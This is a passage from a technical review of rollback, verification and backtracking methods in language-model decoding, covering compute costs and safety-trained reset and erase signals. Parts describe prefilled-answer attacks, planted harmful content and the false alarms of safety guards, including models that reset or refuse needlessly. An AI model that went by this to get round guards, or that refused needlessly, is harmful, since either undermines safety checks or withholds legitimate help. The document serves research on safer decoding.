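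Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main difficulty. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, on GSM8K. A second attempt repaired only 12.3% of wrong solutions. Two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, because the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan. Most therefore had no correct prefix to return to. The two results are compatible if the stronger model in Tyen and colleagues' study more often began with a sound plan, since rollback would then have a correct prefix to keep.

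Hegde also derives a condition for when a retry is worthwhile. If retries repair a share R of the wrong answers and spoil a share D of the right ones, they raise accuracy only when

share of alarms that are correct > D / (R + D)

With R at 12% and D at 4%, at least a quarter of the alarms must be correct. DiVR keeps the original unless an alternative scores higher, which lowers D and makes a less accurate verifier acceptable.

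There is better evidence that the first block's importance carries over. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models a first step that was correct except for its result, which they had changed by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other, even though both could write thousands more tokens and correct themselves.

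Liao and colleagues then had models write 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a separate evaluator, and finished only the most promising ones. A majority vote among these answers was as accurate as finishing all 64 and voting, and took up to 70% less computation. The method never revises an opening that has passed, but it checks the start of the answer, where DiVR makes most of its repairs. Each opening is also 16 times as long as a DiVR block, which may be a more sensible amount of text to evaluate for models that reason at length.

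In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Jeon, Cho and colleagues also found that left-to-right models could often recover when continuing from a short prefix of a failed answer, but rarely from a long one. Adding a word such as "wait" to the end of the prefix made almost no difference. Adding an instruction as a new user message helped much more, so a left-to-right version of DiVR might do better if it changed the prompt as well as the block.

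## Choosing how far back to go in reasoning and code

When a left-to-right model rolls back, it loses everything written after the point it returns to. A short rollback may leave the cause of the error in the prefix. Going back further makes this less likely, but it discards more good work, and the generator may make new mistakes in the additional text it has to rewrite.

In an example from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model judged its answer to a multiple-choice question wrong and traced the error to step 10. It went back to step 9, rewrote the rest and reached the same wrong answer, because the real mistake was in step 6, where it had set up the wrong inequality. A longer rollback then succeeded. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) accordingly gives a detector credit only for finding the first incorrect step, not for noticing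 a later failure.

### Repairing the drafts in the middle of the ranking

Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, choose the distance by looking for the place where an evaluator's score first falls. Their system (SRD) works on several drafts at once:

1. The generator extends n drafts in rounds of 100 tokens.
2. The evaluator scores the drafts and ranks them from r = 0 (best) to r = n − 1. Each draft gets a relative score u = 1 − r/(n − 1).
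3. The system keeps drafts with u of at least 0.5, discards those with u of 0.3 or less, and sends the rest for repair.
4. To repair a draft, the system compares the evaluator's scores at regular intervals, normally every ten tokens. It keeps the text up to the first fall and regenerates what follows at a higher sampling temperature.
5. The repaired draft goes back into the ranking and survives if it reaches the top group. The system limits both the length of a rollback and the number of attempts.

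With ten drafts, the system keeps five, repairs two and discards three. These proportions hardly depend on the drafts' quality, so it keeps half of them even if all ten are wrong.

Suppose a draft scores 1.2 after 10 tokens, 1.9 after 20, 1.7 after 30 and 2.4 after 40. The system keeps the first 20 tokens and rewrites the rest, although the score had recovered by token 40. The rule can discard good work after a brief dip. It can also restart from a point after a mistake, if the score falls only when the mistake becomes visible later in the draft.

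### Discarding weak drafts for good

SRD builds on Speculative Rejection, a simpler method from *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024). Speculative Rejection starts as many answers as the graphics processor's memory can hold. When memory is about to run out, an evaluator ranks the unfinished answers and the system permanently stops a fixed share of them, typically the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory fills up again. At the end, the system returns the highest-scoring finished answer.

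This works if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 answers, a perfectly chosen score cut-off after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best answer. In practice, the ideal cut-off isn't known in advance, but on general instructions, Speculative Rejection on one processor achieved scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match.

The results were more mixed when GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers against those from best-of-120. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, Speculative Rejection won 73.6% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 59.2%. With Mistral-7B, best-of-3,840 did better, winning 76.1% compared with 69.4% for Speculative Rejection.

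Speculative Rejection can't recover a draft that starts well and then goes wrong, or one that the evaluator underrates early on. SRD can recover some of these drafts.

### How much the repairs add

Pu and colleagues tested SRD on mathematics, graduate-level science questions, questions that require combining several documents, and general instructions. SRD came close to best-of-N's accuracy while generating fewer tokens, and it beat Speculative Rejection at small budgets. Best-of-N could still reach higher accuracy on the mathematics and science questions with enough computation.

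On MATH-500, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, ten drafts gave 54.4% accuracy and took 2,166 generated tokens and 7.2 seconds per problem. A hundred drafts gave 64.0% and took 21,840 tokens and 29.8 seconds, where evaluation took 13.5 seconds and drafting took 11.0.

The repairs seem to have contributed very little. In one test, Pu and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.5, which left no middle group to repair and turned SRD into a form of Speculative Rejection. Without repairs, accuracy was 54.0% rather than 54.4%, and the system used 9% fewer tokens. Widening the middle group by lowering the bottom threshold to 0.2 reduced accuracy to 52.7%. Most of the saving over best-of-N in this setting must therefore come from dropping weak drafts early.

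Pu and colleagues also derive a formula for how many fewer initial drafts SRD needs than rejection without repairs:

gain = 1 + ρ × (share sent for repair) / (share kept)

Here ρ is the chance that a repaired draft reaches the top group. They measured ρ at 100% and gains of 1.28 to 1.36, using 50 problems for each number of drafts. But the thresholds largely determine the two shares. With ten drafts, if every repair succeeds, the formula gives 1 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.4, however good or bad the drafts are. The formula also ignores the tokens spent on repairs, and it counts a draft as acceptable based on its rank, even if its answer is wrong.

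The choice of restart point made no clear difference in mathematics. Checking for a fall every 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 tokens gave accuracies between 54.2% and 56.9%, with no trend. On the science questions, intervals of five and ten tokens did best, at 29.7%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, however, so these results are weak evidence about repairing sound reasoning.

### Letting the search return to any earlier draft

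The system in *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each prefix it generates, along with that prefix's score. It can start a new continuation from any stored prefix, so it doesn't have to pick one restart point.

If the system always extends the highest-scoring stored prefixes, it will next choose among those same prefixes and their new continuations, because every older prefix scored lower. One badly overrated prefix can therefore indefinitely keep the system from returning to an older one. Tran and colleagues solve this by drawing a random subset of the stored prefixes and extending the best of them. The subset sometimes leaves out the overrated prefixes, so the system can choose older ones.

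With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 51.6% to 54.7%, while using fewer tokens. A version of particle filtering that can return to old prefixes averaged 53.8%, compared with 51.1% for the same method without that ability, and the two generated almost exactly the same number of tokens. This is good evidence that being able to go back helps when the evaluator makes mistakes.

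The system saves memory by storing old prefixes as text and discarding their key-value caches, so it must process a prefix's text again when it returns to it. Even so, both methods compared well with the alternatives when Tran and colleagues measured running time.

### Ending a segment where the generator is uncertain

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) presents an earlier approach, in which the generator's uncertainty sets the rollback distance. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

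H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. Cascade Reward Sampling ends a segment when uncertainty about the next token is high, which tends to produce segments that are complete in meaning, making them easier to score. If the score is too low, the system erases the segment and samples another. The required score rises as the answer gets longer, so the system can accept an opening with a lower score while still requiring a high score at the end.

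*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compares Cascade Reward Sampling with newer and simpler methods. Zhang had also worked on Cascade Reward Sampling, so poor setup is unlikely to explain its results. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The harmful answers are responses to dangerous requests where the attacker had already written the start of the answer, and the times are for 100 MMLU-Pro questions.

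| Method | Harmful answers | ARC-Challenge (science) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 54.0% | 84.0% | 44.1% | |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 35.6% | 91.8% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Rejecting whole answers | 47.1% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 92.8% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| Lin and Zhang's method | 26.2% | 94.3% | 54.0% | 367 |

Cascade Reward Sampling took less than half as long as best-of-64 but was slightly less accurate. For reasoning, it had no clear advantage over rejecting whole answers, which took only a little longer and scored higher. It did much better than whole-answer rejection against the attacks, perhaps because it can change direction after a sentence or two. With a 3-billion-parameter generator and a weaker evaluator, it raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 39.5% to 40.1%, while best-of-64 reached 44.2%.

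Lin and Zhang's own method also acts where entropy is high, but before regenerating a segment, it inserts tokens chosen to raise the evaluator's score.

### Using tests to decide when and uncertainty to decide where

Code can be run, so it offers a more reliable trigger for rollback than a learned score. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) check a program after each new line. Their system temporarily completes the unfinished program so that it can run, then looks for syntax errors, failed public tests and repeated code. A separate set of hidden tests determines the final score.

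If a check fails, the system first returns to the line named in the error message. After two consecutive failures at the same place, or if the message gives no usable location, it returns to the most uncertain line in the program so far. It also multiplies the weight of the failed continuation by 0.9 to make a different one more likely.

With CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the full system solved 39% of problems, compared with 23% for starting over with the same token budget. It also beat that baseline with the other six generators. But these runs always chose the most probable token, so starting over from the same prompt would normally produce the same program. The baseline's 23% matches the score for writing each program once.

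A separate comparison allowed a little random variation and gave every method 1,536 tokens per problem:

| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens | Average rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start over | 23.2% | 1,224 | |
| Return to the reported line | 32.3% | 935 | 72 |
| Return to the reported line, then to the most uncertain | 41.5% | 644 | 13 |

When the system could return only to the reported line, it often got stuck, averaging 72 rollbacks per problem. When it could also return to other lines, it solved more problems with fewer tokens. But Wu and colleagues did not test returning to a random line or a fixed distance further back, so the gain may come from leaving the reported line, not from using uncertainty to choose where to return.

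Uncertainty was much less useful without the error messages. In another test on HumanEval, choosing the restart point by uncertainty alone raised the score from 23% to only 27%, while using error messages alone raised it to 33%. No measure of uncertainty was consistently best, and two that needed five extra passes through the model for each token had no clear advantage over entropy. On recent competition problems, the full system solved 4 of 90, compared with 2 for each alternative. All the results come from single runs.

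### Accumulating signs of trouble

A single uncertain token can be harmless, and a model stuck in a loop can be very confident. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up evidence over time. Its monitor checks overlapping windows of 64 tokens for uncertainty, repeated phrases and sudden changes in confidence, then compares each window's combined score with reference scores from similar positions in other answers. The share of reference scores at least as high as the window's score is called q, so a small q means the window is unusual.

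The monitor converts q into a factor e, which is large for unusual windows, and updates a running total:

Sⱼ = max(0, Sⱼ₋₁) + log eⱼ

An ordinary window, with q = 0.5, lowers the total by about 0.6, while a window with q = 0.01 raises it by about 1.7. The alarm threshold for MATH-500 was 11.4, so seven windows in a row with q = 0.01 would be enough to trigger the alarm.

After an alarm, the system returns to roughly where the total last began to rise, plus a margin of 64 tokens. It restores the text, the key-value cache and the monitor's records together, because keeping the old total could trigger another alarm immediately. The generator then continues at a lower temperature, with a repetition penalty and the suspect phrases blocked.

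The test used a heavily compressed reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Over three runs of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.5 to 2.8 points). The system generated 5% more tokens. Random interventions gave 54.6% accuracy, but this control is imperfect because it intervened in only 9.4% of answers, while the monitor intervened in 22.6%.

Rolling back without changing how the generator continued scored 54.0%, compared with 55.2% for no intervention in the same run. CARE's plain retries also achieved little, so this is further evidence that a system has to change something besides the length of the prefix. A monitor that checked only for repetition scored 56.0% and the full monitor scored 56.2%, so there is little sign that the other signals helped. On Omni-MATH, a harder test, the score was 16.6% with the full system and 16.7% without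 it. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to solve those problems.

### Watching for sudden changes inside the model

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looks for abrupt changes in the generator's hidden states. At each token, the system compares the direction of the state at layer 16 with its direction one token earlier. If the direction has nearly reversed and entropy is high, the system erases the newest token, adds a steering vector to the hidden state, and generates the token again. The vector comes from a collection of 142, built from differences between the model's states on wrong and correct solutions.

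The system raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 28.8% to 44.0%, while a majority vote among 16 answers reached 36.2%. On the easier GSM8K, the system raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, and the majority vote did better. Each of the three methods solved five of 60 competition problems.

The MATH-500 gain is large, but error detection probably doesn't explain it. In a test on 200 problems, the detector raised an alarm on 40 of the 150 wrong answers (27%) and 11 of the 50 right ones (22%), so an alarm is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The answers were also about three times as long as ordinary ones, although the average of 1.6 rollbacks per problem adds fewer than two passes through the model. Extra room to reason may have contributed to the gain.

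Applying a fixed steering vector throughout, without detection, scored 29.0%. Gupta and Kumar didn't test rollback without steering, or the same steering at random moments, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the detector, the rollback and the vectors. Detection was better at layer 14, but using that layer gave only 29.2% accuracy. Gupta and Kumar suggest this is because they had computed the vectors for layer 16.

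### Starting short and going further back

Direct tests of how far back to erase have produced very different results. On 100 problems, Gupta and Kumar's system scored 44.3% when it erased one token, 41.8% with two and 39.1% with three, though differences this small could be due to chance. Ettifouri and colleagues found that always erasing 1,024 tokens worked about as well as estimating where the trouble began. The fixed distance produced 284 correct answers out of 500, and the estimate produced 281.

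The best rollback distance probably depends on the kind of error and on what changes after the rollback. A loop may already fill hundreds of tokens, while a steering vector can alter the next token directly. Longer rollbacks also worked better in Botta and colleagues' bracket experiment, and most of DiVR's repairs on GSM8K began in the first block, which suggests some mistakes require going back almost to the question.

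A system can also start with a short rollback and go further back only if that fails, as in the inequality example. Suppose 60% of errors lie in the last 50 tokens, the rest lie 51 to 400 tokens back, and a retry always succeeds once the error is erased. Trying 50 tokens first and then 400 means rewriting an average of 50 + 0.4 × 400 = 210 tokens, compared with 400 if the system always goes back the full distance.

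This saving depends on the evaluator detecting that the short retry has failed. Test failures show this clearly in code, but a learned evaluator may accept a plausible continuation of the original mistake.

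## Training a model to undo its own output

Most of the systems described so far run an evaluator alongside the generator, which adds computation to every answer. The alternative is to use the evaluator only during training and teach the generator to signal its own rollbacks. Cundy and Ermon's backspace token was an early example, but it removes only one token at a time. Three later methods, all designed for safety, can remove much more at once.

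### Three signals

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a reset token. When the token appears, the serving software discards the answer so far, and the model starts again.

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) was designed to keep the good parts of the answer. Its model writes a marker, a copy of the faulty passage, a second marker and then a replacement. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) omits the copying. Its model writes the type of violation and the number of tokens to erase, then continues. RLBF first appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings.

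Suppose a user asks what makes a good leader, and the model writes, "A good leader listens to the team and plans ahead. He is smart and confident." The second sentence assumes that leaders are men and should begin with "They are". If each word and full stop is one token, the first sentence has 11 tokens, and the second has six before and after the correction.

| Method | What the model writes next | Good tokens discarded | Faulty tokens repeated | Extra tokens |
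|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Reset token, both sentences again | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| BSAFE | Marker, faulty sentence, marker, corrected sentence | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| RLBF | Violation type, "erase six", corrected sentence | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If 500 good tokens came before the faulty sentence, a reset would take 507 extra tokens, while the other two figures would stay the same.

With the reset token and RLBF, the rollback changes only what the user sees. The generator keeps the rejected text in its key-value cache and continues from it. The rejected text uses up some of the context, but it also gives the second attempt a different prefix from the first, as CARE's self-criticism does.

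### Starting the whole answer again

Zhang and colleagues began with pairs of answers to the same question, one harmful (y⁻) and one harmless (y⁺). A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked openings of the harmful answer, cut at random points, until it found one that was already unsafe. The model then learned to follow that opening with the reset token and the harmless answer. For a question x, the training loss is

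−log Pr(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log Pr(y⁺ | x)

The second term is ordinary training on the harmless answer. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful opening itself.

A second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better answer started harmfully, reset and ended harmlessly, while the worse one stayed harmful. In others, the better answer was harmless throughout, while the worse one started harmlessly, reset and became harmful. The training set had 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones.

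The table gives results for 1,033 harmful requests, with Llama Guard 2 again as the judge. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness, with a maximum score of 10.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Answers with a reset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Both stages, no reset | 10.8% | | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reset, first stage only | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reset, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
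| Llama-3-8B | Both stages, no reset | 5.2% | | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reset, first stage only | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reset, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

The first stage taught the models how to reset, but they rarely did so until the second.

After the second stage, the models reset far too often. A service can make resets rarer at run time by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 20, which should prevent nearly all resets, only doubled Llama's rate of harmful answers, to about 3%. The model had reset half of its answers, but apparently nearly all of those would have been harmless if it had finished them. In one printed example, it refuses a request, resets and refuses again. More than half of the improvement over ordinary training also seems to have come from this training itself rather than from resetting.

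The preference pairs probably explain the false alarms. Whenever a needless reset appeared in the worse answer, a harmful ending followed it, so the model never learned that a needless reset is bad even when the new answer is fine. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs that would teach this but didn't try them.

On these harmful requests, resets delayed the first token that the user keeps by an average of one second and reduced the output of useful tokens by about 12%. On general requests, the model rarely reset, and both effects were small. These figures don't include the effect on services that show text as the model writes it. A reset can come at any point, so such a service has to hide the whole answer until it is complete or accept that text may vanish from the screen.

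### Replacing one passage

To train BSAFE, Sel and colleagues had Google's open model Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers. The answers begin harmlessly and later become harmful, and each harmful passage comes with a safe replacement. Training maximises the probability of the whole correction, which consists of the first marker, the copied passage, the second marker and the replacement. The researchers added general instructions and mathematics problems to preserve the model's other abilities.

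In the main test, models had to continue 100 answers that started well and then began a toxic passage. The ordinary instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B failed on 52% of them and BSAFE on 9%. A model trained to reset failed on 45%, but it used a different research group's method from that of Zhang and colleagues, so this result is weak evidence of how their models would have done.

BSAFE seemed to leave quality intact. Gemma's accuracy went from 66.4% to 66.6% on GSM8K and stayed at 35.4% on the harder MATH. But the training data included practice questions from both benchmarks, so the scores could hide a decline on other tasks. The RLBF paper, which shares several researchers with BSAFE, reports such a decline. On real chat requests, a judge preferred a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data 28.2% of the time, against 71.8% for an ordinary instruction-trained model. The paper attributes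 this to generic examples and low-quality answers in the data.

The BSAFE paper doesn't report how often the model corrects harmless text, or how long corrections take. According to the RLBF paper, RLBF used 72.6 fewer tokens than BSAFE per corrected answer, saving roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

RLBF's training data starts with good answers written by the model being trained. Another model inserts a harmful passage into each answer, so the researchers know exactly how much to erase and how the answer should continue. A model trained on this data almost matched the ordinary model on chat requests, at 49.4% to 50.6%.

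After supervised training on 300,000 such examples comes reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, and a critic, which is another language model, looks for violations. Each answer earns a reward:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no rollback | +1 |
| The model erased a violation, and the result is safe and useful | +1 |
| The model erased a violation, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
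| The model erased harmless text | −0.5 |
| Violation and no rollback | −1 |

The −0.5 penalises needless rollbacks, which the preference pairs of Zhang and colleagues didn't do reliably.

These rewards also imply a threshold for erasing a passage. Suppose the latest passage is harmful with probability q, the rest of the answer is harmless, and corrections always succeed. Erasing the passage then gives an average reward of q − 0.5(1 − q), and keeping it gives (1 − q) − q, so erasing is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If half of all corrections fail, the threshold rises to about 52%.

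A model earns the same reward for erasing a violation as for never writing one, so it has little incentive to avoid writing harmful text. Consistent with this, when the researchers blocked the rollback signals in a finished model, harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary model's 24%. RLBF's safety therefore depends much more on actual rollbacks than the reset method's does.

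The next table gives the range of harmful results across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers planted harmful content partway through the exchange. In the other, the models simply answered harmful requests.

| Training | Planted harmful content | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without rollback | 61–72% | 22–25% |
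| Supervised rollback training only | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| RLBF | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training on planted passages removed more than 90% of the failures on planted content but fewer than half of the failures on harmful requests. Reinforcement learning raised the reduction on harmful requests to more than 90% as well. This is good evidence that a model needs to practise on its own mistakes.

The critic doesn't have to be highly accurate. The main one was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made answers, and replacing it with one that was 82% accurate raised the rate of harmful answers to only 2–4%. However, all 100 answers seem to have contained violations, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often either critic flags harmless text.

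Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within half a point of the ordinary model's. But questions on these subjects rarely resemble a violation, and the paper doesn't report how often the trained model erases harmless text when answering sensitive questions. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains models on their own mistakes, but without an erase signal. During training, a streaming version of Qwen3Guard finds the point where a model's reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model practises continuing from there to a safe answer. Qwen3-8B trained this way responded safely to 98.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 89.0% after similar reinforcement learning without this practice. On the same test, the practice made almost no difference for two older models. Qwen3-8B became slightly more likely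 to refuse harmless questions, and its mathematics scores held up. A model may not need to erase anything if the service hides its reasoning and shows only the final answer.

Reset training, BSAFE, RLBF and *Self-ReSET* all made models more resistant to deliberate manipulation, though Zhang, Chi and colleagues say their own models were still far from adequately robust.

A model that can erase any amount of text won't necessarily do so. *Reviser* (2026) describes small models that write and edit by moving a cursor. Of 68,526 deletions, all but 15 removed the token the model had just typed. When the researchers planted a wrong token, the models either deleted it immediately or left it for at least the next five actions.

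### The generator as its own judge

The main advantage of these methods is that they take few resources to run. Unlike CARE, they don't require a service to load a second model. With random sampling, 14.4% of the ordinary Llama model's answers were harmful, compared with 2.8% for the model trained to reset. Using a separate evaluator to choose the safer of two ordinary answers was still less safe than taking a single answer from the reset model.

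The main objection is that a model may be too lenient about text it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate whether it was correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated the code in the same response in which it wrote it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. A model that signals its own rollbacks also judges its text within the same response, which takes less compute because the model can reuse its key-value cache.

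The bias largely disappeared when models rated code from another model, so a test with planted mistakes can make a self-judging model look better than it is. But Khullar and colleagues tested models that had no special training in rollback. RLBF trains a model on its own mistakes, which may reduce the bias.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's answer. Training on only 5,306 examples of corrections reduced this gap by 76%.

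Tsui's results also suggest that a separate evaluator isn't necessarily better. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Judging from a new conversation apparently helps little if the model doesn't know the right answer. In that case, a separate evaluator would need to be more capable or have other information, such as search results or test output. Harmful text is often easier to recognise than a false statement, which may be why all three rollback methods began with safety.

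Safety rules are harder to change when the evaluator is part of the generator. A company that adds a rule may have to retrain the generator and check that its other abilities haven't suffered. With a separate guard, the company can replace only the guard, and it can use the same guard for several generators.

The usual reply is that the company can adjust the model at run time. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit divides the odds of a reset by about 148. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that this removed most of the extra delay on harmful requests while keeping a similar level of safety. BSAFE and RLBF have separate signals for different kinds of violation, so a service for medical researchers could turn off the health rule and keep the rest.

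Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that raising the reset token's logit didn't make the model any safer, so adjusting the logit is useful mainly for reducing rollbacks. It also can't make the model enforce a rule it wasn't trained on.

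## What checking and rollback cost in compute and waiting time

Training the generator to signal its own rollbacks removes the need for a separate evaluator, but the service still has to generate the text that the model later erases. Total compute, the wait for the first visible word, and the wait for the full answer are separate measures, and some techniques reduce one but increase another.

### A cost formula

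Suppose a finished answer has n blocks, and the system rolls back R times while writing it, erasing one block each time. The generator then writes n + R blocks, and the evaluator checks each of them once, so

total compute = (n + R) × (g + v) + R × k

where g is the compute for writing a block, v is the compute for one check, and k is the compute for restoring the key-value cache after a rollback. If each rollback erases d blocks, n + R becomes n + dR.

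The restoration cost k is usually close to zero, except in systems that delete old caches, such as Tran and colleagues' search.

If the models run one at a time, the same formula gives the wait for the full answer, with seconds in place of compute. The wait for the first word can be much shorter if the system releases each block as soon as it is accepted. A system that checks only finished answers shows nothing until the end.

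### Ten blocks, checked one by one or all at once

In an invented example, an answer has ten blocks, and each new block has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The evaluator rejects 10% of good text and accepts 20% of bad text. The system retries until the evaluator accepts.

If the evaluator checks each block, it accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of attempts. A block takes 1/0.83 ≈ 1.2 attempts on average, so a ten-block answer takes about 12 block generations. Of the accepted blocks, 0.81/0.83 = 97.6% are right, so all ten are right about 78% of the time.

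Suppose instead that the evaluator checks only finished answers, with the same error rates, and the system starts over after each rejection. All ten blocks are right in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of attempts. The evaluator accepts 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2 ≈ 44% of attempts, so an accepted answer takes an average of 2.25 attempts, or about 22.5 block generations. About 71% of accepted answers are fully correct.

The checks also use compute. If one check takes v times as much compute as writing a block, the totals, measured in block generations, are 12.05 × (1 + v) for block checks and 2.25 × (10 + v) for final checks. These are equal when v is about 1.07, so checking every block uses less compute overall unless a check takes more compute than writing a block.

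That break-even point assumes that checking a finished answer takes the same compute as checking one block. If the compute grows with the amount of text, the comparison depends on whether the evaluator has its own key-value cache. With a cache, the evaluator reads each block once, and checking every block always takes less compute in this example than checking only the finished answer. An evaluator without a cache rereads the whole prefix at every check, which adds up to 55 blocks of reading over ten checks even with no retries. Checking every block then takes less compute only if reading a block takes less than about 0.24 times the compute of generating one.

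The gap in waiting time is wider. Not counting the time for the checks, the first words appear after an average of 1.2 block generations with block checks and 22.5 with final checks.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the average number of blocks written and the share of returned answers that are fully correct.

| Assumption | Each block checked | Finished answer checked |
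|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12.0 blocks, 78% | 22.5 blocks, 71% |
| One retry, then accept whatever comes | 11.7 blocks, 69% | 15.6 blocks, 51% |
| 10% of blocks come out wrong every time | 15.0 blocks, 35% | 36.4 blocks, 35% |
| Final evaluator has only 5% false alarms and 5% misses | 12.0 blocks, 78% | 27.5 blocks, 91% |
| 30% of attempts start with a bad plan | 12.3 blocks, 80% | 14.4 blocks, 92% |

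Retries are most harmful when they repeat the mistake. If the generator always gets certain blocks wrong, neither method improves on the 35% it achieves unchecked, and the retries end only when the evaluator misses an error. Real generators fall between the extremes, but the Sudoku test by Oh and colleagues was close to this one.

Allowing one retry per block gives more than three quarters of the improvement from unlimited retries. A low retry limit therefore loses little of the improvement when retries are independent, and it prevents most of the wasted retries when they are not independent.

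In the fourth case, the final check is more accurate, because complete text is often easier to judge. It gives better answers than block checks but requires generating more than twice as much text.

In the last case, a bad plan makes each block wrong a third of the time, and erasing one block leaves the plan in place. The average error rate per block is still 10%. Starting over now works much better because it replaces the plan, and it uses only slightly more compute. If a check takes more than about a fifth of the compute needed to generate a block, starting over also uses less compute.

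Complete answers also have an advantage in waiting time, because a computer can write several at once, while block-by-block correction has to happen in order. In 83% of cases, the evaluator accepts at least one of three answers written in parallel. Writing the three takes 30 block generations of compute, but the user waits for only ten.

### Making the checks cheaper

Evaluators that read the generator's hidden states add little computation. Across three generators with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the small classifier in *PGuard* reduced tokens per second by at most 2.9% and lengthened the wait for the first token by at most 3.6%. Running a second large model as the guard raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times the original.

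Even a small classifier can slow a large generator if the generator has to stop for each score. One version of PGuard initially reduced throughput by 4.6% to 5.3%. Its designers cut the loss to between 1.5% and 2.0%, partly by combining many small operations and by letting generation continue while scores were being transferred. They also had the classifier produce a score only once every ten tokens. The classifier still updates a running summary at every token, so it doesn't skip any text between scores.

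A check that takes little compute can still add computation and waiting time through false alarms. In tests designed to provoke needless refusals, PGuard's versions flagged 4.2% to 7.1% of harmless answers, compared with 0.45% for the token-level version of Qwen3Guard. PGuard's designers suggest passing flagged answers to a larger guard. PGuard flagged only 0.215% of answers to ordinary instructions, so the larger guard would seldom run, but it couldn't catch harmful answers that PGuard missed.

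Another way to reduce the wait is to keep writing during a check. Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence-sized piece of text until it passes their guard's check, while the generator writes the next piece. They estimated the delay by replaying answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 pieces. Each guard call took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds per answer, while overlapping the checks with writing added only 36, because only the last check ran after the writing had finished. The added delay stayed the same at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, it rose to 102.5 milliseconds because the generator finished each piece before the guard had checked the previous one.

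Overlapping doesn't reduce the guard's compute, since it still runs 16 times. The 36 milliseconds also don't include the longer wait for the first word. At 80 tokens per second, a ten-token piece takes 125 milliseconds to write, so the first words appear after about 161 milliseconds, compared with about 13 milliseconds for the first token without a guard.

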